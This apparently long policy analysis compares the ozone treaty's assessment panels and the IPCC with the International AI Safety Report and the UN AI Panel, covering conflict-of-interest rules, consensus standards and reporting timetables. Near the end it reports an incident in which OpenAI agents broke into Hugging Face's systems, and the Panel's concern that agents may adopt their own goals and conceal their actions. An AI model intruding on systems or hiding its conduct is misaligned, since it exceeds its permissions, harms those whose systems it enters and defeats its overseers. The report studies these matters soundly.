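The 1987 Protocol required developed countries only to halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. These chemicals were then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that the evidence pointed to human-made chlorine as the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes. The first assessment under the treaty followed in 1989. An early paper for the negotiators, kept by the Ozone Secretariat, described the danger in terms a minister could use, stating that a 1% loss of ozone might cause a 3% increase in non-melanoma skin cancer.

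In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs altogether. They also added ten more CFCs and two other chemicals to the list and created the fund for developing countries (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026). A second assessment followed in 1991, and a special supplement on methyl bromide in 1992. In Copenhagen that year, the parties brought the CFC phase-out forward and placed the first controls on methyl bromide.

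This sequence is consistent with the assessments having driven the changes, but it does not prove that they did, because other factors also mattered. By 1990 chemical companies were developing substitutes, which made a phase-out cheaper, and the promise of money made it easier for developing countries to accept. The methyl bromide controls are probably the clearest case of an assessment driving a change, because a report on that one chemical came out in the year governments first regulated it. Article 6 also helped. Before they knew what the scientists would find, governments had promised to review the controls, so nobody had to persuade them to reopen the treaty.

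Later assessments were less closely linked to changes in the treaty's controls. For 2002 to 2022, NOAA's chronology lists six full assessments but only two such changes, in 2007 and 2016. By then the parties had already restricted the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and the assessments increasingly served to check whether the restrictions worked.

### The missing CFC-11

In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years when they should have been falling. The treaty had banned almost all production worldwide from 2010 and countries were reporting almost none, so somebody was apparently making it illegally.

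The ozone panels had not discovered the increase in emissions, but the parties could refer it to them. Later that year, the parties asked the science panel to examine the emissions and the technology panel to look for likely sources. Meanwhile, researchers used measurements from nearby monitoring stations to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell substantially, mostly before the science panel published its full report in 2021.

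The speed suggests that the measurements, and the embarrassment they caused, mattered more than the formal assessment. The panels still gave governments a common account, which was that scientists had located the source of at least half of the unexpected emissions but could not tell, because of gaps in monitoring, whether all of them had stopped. The highlights of the 2022 assessment refer to "the source region" without naming China, so scientists can evidently be diplomatic even when governments have no vote on the text.

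A similar discrepancy, in emissions of HFC-23, has been harder to resolve. HFC-23 is a very powerful greenhouse gas that is mainly a by-product of making another chemical. The 2022 assessment put global emissions at up to eight times the expected level. According to IISD, discrepancies between monitored and reported emissions were among the more contentious items at the parties' annual meeting in 2025. In November 2026, after another update from the panels, the parties encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked the science panel for further analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

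More analysis may well help, because scientists do not yet fully understand the discrepancy. But asking for another report can also be an easy way to postpone a decision, and the request procedure allows governments to respond to an answer with another question.

### Industry experts and accusations of bias

Company engineers often know better than academics whether a new coolant will work in a real refrigerator, what it will cost and when a factory could supply it. The ozone panels therefore include people with close ties to industry. For example, the chapter for policymakers in the 2026 science assessment has an author from a trade association for makers of air conditioners and refrigeration equipment, according to NOAA's list of contributors. She also sits on the technology panel.

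Panel members are easy to accuse of bias. An employee of a company that sells an old chemical may gain by understating how ready a substitute is, and an employee of the substitute's manufacturer may gain by overstating it. Consultants can have such ties too. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP members* shows that Marta Pizano, who co-chairs the methyl bromide committee, has declared that she often works for the agencies that implement the treaty and has been involved with methyl bromide users. That history is why she knows what the growers need, though a critic could also treat it as a reason for suspicion.

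The parties decided to keep such people and regulate them. They first asked the technology panel to revise its draft rules on recusal in the light of those in other international bodies, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, and adopted a full set in 2012. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* contains these main rules:

- Members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. They cannot be current representatives of a party.
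- Every year they disclose relevant jobs, shares, patents, research grants and the source of any funding for their panel work. They report material changes within 30 days.
- They may withhold confidential commercial or government information, but must declare that they are doing so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.
- As at the IPCC, a strong opinion is not a conflict of interest. The panel should balance members' affiliations as well as their views.
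- If consultation fails to resolve a conflict, three quarters of the technology panel can vote to exclude one of its members from a defined area of work.
- The experts write their reports by consensus, but must reflect minority views.

The ozone rules are more open in practice than the IPCC's because the Ozone Secretariat publishes members' declarations on its website. The rule on withheld information is also sensible, because it lets members keep an employer's secrets but bars them from using those secrets to influence a discussion that colleagues can't fully follow.

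Enforcement is the weakest part of the conflict-of-interest rules, which make it easier to see a conflict and act on it but can't ensure that anyone will. Members of a small panel who have worked together for years may hesitate to vote against one another. The advisory body on conflicts consists of officials of the parties, who may have their own reasons to protect or remove an expert. The panel can dismiss a member by a two-thirds vote but, oddly, needs a larger majority to exclude a member from a single topic.

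The mix of companies on the technology panel is another safeguard. The panel is supposed to include expertise in different alternatives, and a company that sells one substitute has good reason to point out false claims about another. AI developers also compete, and would probably be willing to criticise one another's products. But they all sell the same general kind of product, so they would all benefit from a finding that it is safe enough to sell. A panel of their employees would have no obvious equivalent of the company that profits when an older product is phased out.

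### What could work for AI without an ozone treaty

The ozone panels' most important advantage over any AI body is a binding treaty under which countries apply for exemptions. Canada had to supply data on its strawberry growers to get methyl bromide for them. No government currently needs an international panel's recommendation before one of its companies can train or release an AI model, so an AI panel can only ask for information.

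The ozone panels also deal with a fairly short list of chemicals, and a tonne of methyl bromide is the same in Canada as anywhere else. AI changes much faster and has no comparable unit, so an AI panel usually couldn't make a recommendation as precise as 2.85 tonnes.

The parties' willingness also matters. Most governments in the ozone talks have accepted the goal and want to know how to reach it, although HFC-23 shows that this willingness has limits. Governments have no comparable goal for frontier AI, and the US voted against the UN AI Panel's membership.

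This kind of panel could be useful even under a weak AI agreement. The Montreal Protocol was weak in 1987, and governments strengthened it partly because they had committed themselves to regular reviews. A modest AI agreement that also required regular reviews might develop the same way. Without any agreement, though, the experts' findings would have no fixed place in a negotiation.

Several features need no treaty at all:

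- **Expert sign-off.** Scientists from outside the writing team can approve a summary line by line together with its authors. This brings some of the scrutiny of an IPCC session without giving governments a veto.
- **Written requests.** Governments can put a specific question to experts and set a deadline, even if they have made no promise to act on the answer.
- **Temporary task forces.** A small panel can recruit specialists for one question and dissolve the group afterwards, which avoids giving a permanent seat to every specialism.
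- **Public declarations and recusal.** The UN AI Panel could adopt most of the 2012 rules with little change. They would fill several of the gaps in its own rules on conflicts of interest, including who acts on a disclosure.

Recommendations on individual cases would need some prior agreement, though not necessarily a treaty. If a group of governments agreed on the safeguards a company must have before releasing a model with a certain dangerous capability, they could ask experts whether a particular company had them. If the experts also had to decide which safeguards to require, a government that disliked their answer could fairly object that they were making policy.

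The independent check on what countries report is the hardest thing to copy for AI. Scientists could detect the unreported CFC-11 because it had escaped into air that anyone could sample. Outsiders can test a released AI model and investigate a public incident, but a model that a company uses only internally may leave no trace that they can measure. If a government reported that its companies had no such model, an AI panel would usually have no way to check.

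## How expert-owned AI reports are written and signed off

Scientists have the final say in both international AI assessments, as they do on the ozone panels, but the two assessments settle disputes differently. The International AI Safety Report has a single chair who can decide any argument over wording, while nobody on the 40-member UN AI Panel has that power.

### A chair with the final say

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a shared account of what the most advanced AI could do and what might go wrong. The rules for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give its chair, Yoshua Bengio, the power to decide the scope, pick the writers and make the final decision on the content, including the wording.

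Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Governments represented at the Bletchley summit nominated 31 members, and the UN nominated one. The advisers meet at least twice while each report is being written, and they comment on drafts. They can in principle change anything in a report, but only by persuading the writers or the chair.

Suppose a nominee objects to a sentence about how easily users can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model. The secretariat collects the objection along with everyone else's, and the chair looks for wording that all the advisers can accept. If there is none, the chair decides. The nominee then sees a near-final version and may have their disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

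At the IPCC, an objector has some leverage because participants generally want to avoid such footnotes. Bengio could print the footnote and keep the sentence. The writers have to explain disagreement in the wider scientific community separately, in the report itself.

These rules covered only the first report, which had an interim and a full version. The UK planned to review the rules before any later report. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the nominees' contribution as "technical feedback only". Specialists read the early drafts. A full draft then went to the nominees, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate". Companies could therefore correct mistakes about their own models without having a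 vote on the result, which is about the right role for them. The second edition's description of the process does not mention footnotes for dissenting nominees.

It is also harder to tell whose opinion the second edition expresses. The writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, but the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it. According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any supporting government. Such disclaimers are common and protect people who agree with most of a long document. But a delegate who quotes the Safety Report can say only that a respected group of scientists wrote it, whereas a sentence from an IPCC summary also has governments' approval.

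The UK is much more involved in producing the report than any other government. Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat work for its AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises on the choice of writers, gathers the nominees' comments and coordinates the resulting edits. The British state also owns the copyright. None of this shows that British officials changed a finding, and the chair could overrule them if they tried. But a suspicious government would have to trust that they hadn't, because the 2024 rules do not require anyone to publish the comments or the writers' replies.

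### Who backed the 2026 edition

About 30 countries and some international organisations nominated the members of the advisory panel that backs the Safety Report, according to the press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. News coverage often describes the countries themselves as backing the report, but each one only sends an expert to comment on it, and no government signs the findings.

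Ali's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* counts 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, including the United States, for the first full report, published in January 2025. For the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations plus the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The 29 nations include China, India, Saudi Arabia and the UK, but not the United States.

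Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to support the final version. It isn't clear whether American officials disliked the content. Their government had just left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, so they may have been avoiding international commitments in general.

The US refusal did not delay the report or change its wording. In an IPCC session, an unhappy American delegation could have held up the summary until other governments made concessions. The writers had already received the US comments, so they lost little technical advice. But they can no longer tell other governments that the country with most of the leading developers took part to the end. That will matter more if the US later disputes a finding.

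Governments can make political statements in a foreword. Ministers from the UK and India each wrote one for the 2026 edition. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called responsible openness of AI models and fair access to computing power and data "essential". The report's writers make no policy recommendations, so they could not have said this in the main text. A signed foreword is a good place for such statements because it shows readers who is making them and leaves the findings unchanged.

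### A narrower subject, chosen quickly

The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems, and drops its predecessor's coverage of bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio explains the narrower scope by saying that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier, so careful analysis is most useful there, and that other assessments, including the UN AI Panel's, can cover the rest. The report still covers AI's effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions, so it is not limited to catastrophic risks.

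IPCC delegates would probably have spent days on a cut like this. Bengio consulted widely but didn't need anyone's consent, and the report is clearer as a result. But a government mainly worried about biased software had no formal way to keep that subject in, and now has to rely on the UN AI Panel, which Bengio also co-chairs.

### How forty scientists reached "broad consensus"

The UN AI Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Governments had left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure, and it had less than four months to publish something.

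The co-chairs described the Panel's process to the General Assembly on 19 June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). The Panel chose seven themes, each with a working group, and members ranked the groups by where they thought they could contribute most. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the content.

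In April the members met for three days in Madrid, where they settled the structure and set up an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. This group made urgent drafting decisions, and any other member could join its weekly meetings. There were more than 60 online meetings in all. Ressa later said the writing itself took about a month and a half.

In Madrid the members also asked what would happen if one member's strong disagreement with a conclusion held up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and either sign off or refuse. A refusal would appear at the end of the report but would not stop publication. According to Bengio, nobody refused.

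The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report's page lists seven themes, from the science of AI to child safety. The United Nations states on the Panel's website that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Delegates at the June briefing were still asking what the report would contain, which suggests that they had not seen a draft.

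The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in its disclaimer that the report is "a broad consensus among its members" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This standard is much looser than the IPCC's sentence-by-sentence consensus, because a member who thinks some findings are wrong can still sign off on the whole report.

The looser standard made it possible to finish by July, and it stops a single member from deleting a finding. But readers can't tell a conclusion that all 40 members hold from one that 15 of them doubt. The co-chairs have also described the standard differently from each other. At the launch, in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*, Ressa called the text "the minimum we all agree on". Bengio had told the Assembly that consensus sometimes meant writing about things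 on which "a sufficient majority" agreed, which fits the disclaimer better.

Ressa also called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who have to agree will move towards the centre. That is plausible, and it means that experts face pressure to be cautious even when governments are not involved. But a member who thought the dangers were overstated could equally call the same text a ceiling. Without a record of who disagreed and in which direction, outsiders cannot check the co-chair's description.

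The Panel seems to have skipped outside review as well. Its account of the process mentions no external reviewers and leaves consultation with other experts for later. One small sign of the hurry is that members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" in the disclaimer, presumably meaning "unanimous".

### The critique from Umeå

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden published the most thorough criticism of the Panel's procedure, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), a week after the report came out. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea. She and her colleagues object that outsiders cannot check whether anyone has captured the Panel, though they do not accuse anyone of doing so.

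Their first objection is about method. The Panel's job is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but it published a smooth text without explaining how it had weighed evidence, ranked topics or decided what to do when members differed. Forty experts from many fields ought to disagree, and their disagreements would be useful to readers.

Tucker and colleagues also object to the evidence. The Panel warns that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, but its own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on what they call developer-produced and "developer-adjacent" evidence. "Developer-adjacent" is a broad term that includes, for instance, the Panel's chart of test scores, which uses data compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that does not build frontier models. A more worrying example comes from the personal blog flyingpenguin. According to its post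 *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, the claims about an Anthropic model in the box on dangerous cyber capabilities rest on two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's project.

Leaving such evidence out would not help much, because often nobody outside the company has any. The Panel could instead mark each important finding to show whether the evidence came from the developer, someone working with the developer, or an independent group. That would take a few words per finding and let delegates judge how much weight to give each one.

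The complaint about priorities is weaker. Tucker and colleagues think the report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much space compared with the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research interests of some prominent Panel members. But the executive summary's discussion of risk starts with sexual abuse images, deepfakes and chatbots linked to deaths, before it turns to catastrophe. Tucker and colleagues are right that the Panel should explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

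They also think the Panel dismisses existing laws, such as the EU's AI Act, as unfit for frontier models, and so pushes governments towards improvised action. Their example of such action is an American order in June 2026 that made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide for 18 days. The order came before the report, so the Panel's work can't have caused it.

The last complaints concern money and staff. The Panel names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It does not publish the amounts, any conditions, or members' declarations of interest. The UN office that coordinates the secretariat has its own policy agenda.

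Tucker and colleagues end with five proposals, the first three for the Panel and the last two for UN member states and the UN Secretariat.

| Proposal | What was already in place |
|---|---|
| Publish a method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and handling disagreement, including what counts as consensus | Bengio's spoken account of the final sign-off |
| Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, evidence submissions and replies to expert feedback | A short description of the meetings and working groups |
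| Present competing views, with agreed terms for confidence and uncertainty | A place for dissent at the end of the report, which nobody used |
| Publish members' interests and the terms of all funding; set up a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal | Donors' names, and disclosures that members make privately |
| Pool the funding so that no donor pays for a particular output; separate the scientific work from the secretariat | Drafting staff who answer to the Panel on content |

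The fifth proposal does not account for the partial separation that already existed between the report's staff and the UN office. According to the report's small print, three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and they reported to the Panel, not the UN office, on matters of content. This falls short of the separation Tucker and colleagues want, because these staff had to share what they produced with the secretariat, and nine officials from UN agencies and departments served as rapporteurs.

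The second proposal could do harm if the Panel followed it exactly as written. The Panel's members include citizens of China, Iran and Russia and employees of American technology companies. Some of them might speak less freely if their governments or employers could read what they said in a meeting. Publishing anonymous review comments with the Panel's replies would give outsiders most of the benefit at less risk. The first and third proposals would take little effort, and the Panel could adopt both before its next report.

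### What the Panel has said in reply

The Panel does not seem to have answered Tucker and colleagues publicly. The closest it came was at the June briefing, three weeks before their article, when the EU asked the co-chairs several of the same questions. It asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest, given that many members have ties to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes, and how the report would reflect real scientific disagreement.

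Ressa answered that members disclose their interests continually, confidentiality rules apply, and the Panel strictly limits who can enter its meetings or see its documents. If somebody suspects undue influence, members discuss it among themselves. Members have also promised, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government or other source. These safeguards are real, but they all operate in private, so they mainly reassure people who already trust the Panel.

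*UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. Such ties need not have influenced any finding, but once an institution admits to a conflict, people will want to know who examined it and what they decided. They can't learn this from private disclosure. The IPCC's committee at least has a procedure for examining conflicts and deciding what to do about them.

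### Can a definition take sides?

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the Panel for describing AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio compares this description with earlier official definitions and finds that references to the people who build the systems have gradually disappeared.

| Text | Who or what sets the system's objectives | Where its autonomy comes from |
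|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Objectives are "human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| OECD, 2023 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit" | Systems vary in it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit" | A system is "designed to operate" with it |
| UN AI Panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | Systems have "varying degrees" of it |

He argues that the definition of AI affects what readers ask about it. Readers who are told that AI learns from experience and acts will ask what the system might do, while those who are told that a company designs it for a purpose will ask what the company chose and whether it should pay for the damage. The Panel wanted neutral wording, but in his view it took a political position by leaving out the designers. He connects this to Bengio's warnings about existential risk, which he thinks help the industry by making its products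 seem powerful.

The wording matters because governments may copy a UN definition into law, and a lawyer defending a developer would prefer this one to the OECD's first version. The Panel could fix the definition by adding that people design and train these systems.

"Erases" is too strong, though, because the Panel also writes that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and Salvaggio himself quotes a sentence that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. He offers no evidence that Bengio's views shaped the definition, which mostly follows the OECD's. The OECD, an organisation of governments, dropped "human-defined" in 2023, so government control of the text would not necessarily have kept designers in the definition.

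### Findings that governments or companies might have cut

Asked at the July launch why the Panel makes no recommendations, Bengio said that when truth and preferences mix, "the truth gets distorted". He gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who had seen that wrangling had advised the Panel to separate the science from the policy.

Governments would probably have contested some passages in the two AI reports in an approval session. The clearest example is the Panel's comparison of countries, which reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. It also names the Dutch company ASML, Taiwan's TSMC and America's NVIDIA as dominant suppliers at different stages of chip production, and refers to the "coercive power" of withdrawing access to computing. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed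 figures that grouped countries by income, a milder comparison.

Companies would have had objections too. The Panel concludes that, without independent testing, assurance that AI is safe "largely depends on developer goodwill". It also rates developers' ability to prevent misuse of their models as "Maximum but currently insufficient" for closed models and "Almost none" for models that anyone can download. The first rating is awkward for the leading American companies and the second for the Chinese developers of the best downloadable models, so both governments would have had a reason to ask for softer wording. None of the Panel's four members from large American technology companies refused to sign.

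In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went further and assessed an incident at a named company, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its brief drew the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but the Panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The US government seems very unlikely to have agreed to that brief sentence by sentence.

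The Safety Report says that "state-associated groups" are using AI tools in cyber operations, according to security analyses by AI companies. Several of the governments with nominees on the advisory panel run such operations or face accusations of doing so. The report's list of key developments doesn't name a state, much as the ozone panel wrote "the source region" when it meant eastern China.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because governments were never asked to approve these sentences and nobody knows which ones would have survived. But the sentences deal with rankings of countries and blame for particular actors, the subjects on which IPCC summaries have lost the most content.

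### What independence leaves exposed

Funding can give governments influence over a report they can't edit. The UN AI Panel depends on donations, and Bengio asked delegates at the June briefing to keep paying for meetings like the one in Madrid. Nothing suggests that a government attached conditions, but a panel that has to ask the people it informs for money each year could become reluctant to annoy them, and rules about who approves the text wouldn't reveal that reluctance.

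Independence also doesn't guarantee the scientists access to evidence. They can write that safety depends on developers' goodwill, but they rely on that goodwill for much of what they know. A company can't delete a finding it dislikes, but it can share less information next time.

Leaving governments out also removes a useful kind of reader. At the launch, Ressa said one of the report's conclusions was that the "most urgent governance shift" is from moderating content to changing the systems that spread it. That may be right, but it sounds like a policy recommendation, and a delegate in an approval session would have quickly objected. Letting governments comment in writing, without the power to block anything, would catch most such slips. It would also give them less reason to complain that a panel they created had ignored them.

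The two assessments are also less independent of each other than they appear. Bengio leads both. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN AI Panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of impacts and risks. When the two agree, a negotiator should not treat that as independent confirmation. Sharing people saves effort and avoids pointless contradictions, but an attack like Salvaggio's on Bengio's judgement weakens both reports. The simplest remedy would be for somebody else to lead one of them.

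## How often to report, and how fast

The UN AI Panel wrote its first report in under four months, partly because no government had to approve it and no outside expert seems to have reviewed it. A slower report can go through more review and win more political support, but each round of review takes weeks or months, and AI may change in the meantime.

### Where the years go

An assessment takes six to seven years at the IPCC, about three at IPBES and one at the UN AI Panel, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He calls the longer cycles infamous but says they give reviewers time to examine the drafts properly.

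The IPCC's seventh assessment, now under way, took 25 months to reach the writing stage. It began in July 2023, when governments elected new leaders (Keating 2026, *Q&A*). Governments agreed the outlines of the three main volumes in February 2025, and the IPCC selected the authors that August. The co-chairs' plan allowed another 33 months for writing and review before governments approve the first volume in May 2028. A synthesis report should follow in 2029.

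The approval sessions take up little of this time, at a week or two per volume. Abolishing them and the last round of government comments would save a few months at most. An AI body would save much more by settling its outline quickly, as the UN AI Panel did at a three-day meeting in Madrid, and by running fewer reviews. IPBES goes through similar stages to the IPCC but usually assesses one subject at a time and needs fewer people.

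### How much can change between reports

According to the study that the UN AI Panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, it would double 11.1 to 19.5 times between reports issued on an IPCC cycle of six and a half years.

| Body | Months between reports | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 78 | 11.1 to 19.5 | About 2,300 to 740,000 times |
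| Ozone panels | 48 | 6.9 to 12 | About 120 to 4,100 times |
| IPBES | 36 | 5.1 to 9 | About 35 to 510 times |
| UN AI Panel | 12 | 1.7 to 3 | About 3 to 8 times |

The table shows how fast a description of AI's abilities would go out of date if the recent rate continued. It is not a forecast. After 19.5 doublings, a system that can now do a one-hour task could do one that takes a person 740,000 hours, or roughly 400 years of full-time work. Nobody has evidence that the trend will last that long, and it covers only some kinds of software work. The true lag is somewhat longer, because authors stop accepting new studies some time before they publish.

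Other parts of an AI assessment go out of date more slowly. A chapter on how companies decide what to disclose, for example, probably doesn't need rewriting every four months. A body could update its findings on capabilities often and leave the rest for a longer report.

### The fight over the IPCC's calendar

Under the Paris Agreement, governments hold a review of their collective progress on climate change every five years, called the global stocktake. The first ended in 2023 and drew on the IPCC's sixth assessment. The second ends at the UN climate summit in November 2028, and since January 2024 governments have argued over whether the seventh assessment should be ready for it.

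The IPCC anticipated the problem. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes three remedies that the panel considered in 2017. The panel could shorten its cycle to five years, lengthen it to ten with an update halfway through, or keep it at seven and write special reports for the stocktake. The group studying the question could not agree on a recommendation.

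Basu reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) that many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three volumes in 2028, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport's *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2025) gives the fullest record of their arguments, from the October 2025 session in Lima. India argued that the stocktake is not the IPCC's concern and that no rule requires the reports to meet the stocktake's deadline. Russia suggested that governments could postpone the stocktake instead. Kenya called a realistic timetable "a great equalizer", because back-to-back reviews burden the few officials who coordinate a developing country's comments.

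Supporters of the 2028 dates replied that the plan was no more rushed than the previous assessment. Sweden pointed out that more time would also mean more literature to read. Australia said that countries with little climate science of their own rely on IPCC reports in international meetings.

Kenya's complaint deserves to be taken seriously, since many developing countries already struggle to review drafts. But Vanuatu, Nauru and the Cook Islands accepted the faster timetable with far fewer officials than India or Russia, so a shortage of staff can't explain the whole split. Saudi Arabia's oil industry gives it an obvious reason to want the volume on cutting emissions to come out too late for the stocktake. Kenya has no comparable industry, and it would be unfair to assume that every country that wanted a slower timetable has the same motive.

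In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa and, according to Bomzan, narrowed seven possible timetables to four:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions | Volumes ready for the 2028 summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Three |

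Option 1 is the compromise the co-chairs offered in Lima, and option 3 follows submissions from Saudi Arabia and India. The volume on physical science would be ready in time under all four options, so the dispute is about the two volumes on damage and remedies. Even option 1 would be late for part of the stocktake, because the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028.

The meeting ran past its scheduled end, many delegations from poor and island states had to leave, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended it (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*). Small delegations had had to leave meetings early before. In Hangzhou in 2025, delegates worked for more than 38 hours straight at the end and still postponed the dates (Merner, 2025, *Delays and Disagreements*).

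Addis Ababa was the sixth session in a row to end without a timetable. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting, Skea had warned that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. In December governments postponed the decision again, to a March session in Singapore. The authors have so far worked to the original dates, so a late agreement might still save some of the plan. But the governments that wanted a later report have already gained a good deal of delay without persuading anyone, because setting a date requires consensus and they only had to keep objecting.

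### When the calendar reaches the budget

The argument then spread to the budget. In Lima, Saudi Arabia asked to delete two routine paragraphs noting the forecast budgets for 2027 and 2028, arguing that they would prejudge the timetable. A year later, governments left Addis Ababa with no budget for 2027. The Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat may not spend even the money it has, so author meetings would have stopped.

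According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December meeting, governments approved a partial budget on 4 December 2026 after three days of online talks, and Skea called it a "severe compromise". Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the work on physical science, thought the IPCC's announcement was too cheerful. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes him as saying the work could go on "but under very difficult conditions".

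The online format also made it harder for African countries to take part. More than 30 of them had warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. This is evidence that meeting online does not easily include small delegations.

A government that can't change a finding may still be able to delay it until after the decision it was meant to inform. The founders of an assessment body can make this harder by writing the schedule into its founding text. The Montreal Protocol requires an assessment at least every four years, and the General Assembly's resolution requires one AI report a year, in time for the Global Dialogue. To delay either, a government would have to get others to change or ignore the text, rather than simply withhold its consent. But neither text guarantees funding,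 and the UN AI Panel depends on donations.

### Short updates between full reports

Both AI assessments now publish shorter papers between their main reports, much like the special reports that the IPCC considered in 2017. The International AI Safety Report issued two Key Updates between its first edition, in January 2025, and its second, in February 2026. The first update, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second, a month later, covered technical safeguards and how developers manage risk.

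The October update came nine months after the first edition, long enough for one or two doublings at the rate above, so it made sense to start with capabilities. Because the chair has the final say over content, neither paper required a meeting of governments before release. But such updates leave delegates to read several documents together and work out which older findings still hold, so each update should list the findings it replaces.

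The UN AI Panel uses thematic briefs in the same way. It also plans to revise its preliminary report during the year.

### A brief written in weeks

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief is about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems between May and July. The Panel's general finding is that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

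The Panel produced the whole brief within perhaps eight to twelve weeks of the incident ending, whereas an IPCC volume spends about eight weeks on its first expert review alone. The Panel could work this fast because others had already investigated. It drew on the two companies' disclosures, wider research, and an independent inquiry by METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI systems. If the companies had disclosed nothing, the Panel would have had very little to assess.

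The Panel released the text as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. It promised to post later versions at the same address and list the earlier ones, a good practice because it lets readers see what changed. As with the main report, the UN neither reviewed nor approved the findings. The Panel mentions no outside reviewers in its description of the brief, and Oweke had noted in June that such briefs would receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

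Even an unedited paper attracts news coverage. The Panel describes the brief as a review of options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, with no recommendations. But the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), quotes one member as saying, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's own news service then reported that the Panel had called for better safeguards because "current firewalls" were unravelling (UN News, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). The press release had made a much broader claim, that the traditional model of safeguarding in general was unravelling. Most delegates will have seen the news story first, so a body that publishes quickly should check its press release as carefully as the paper.

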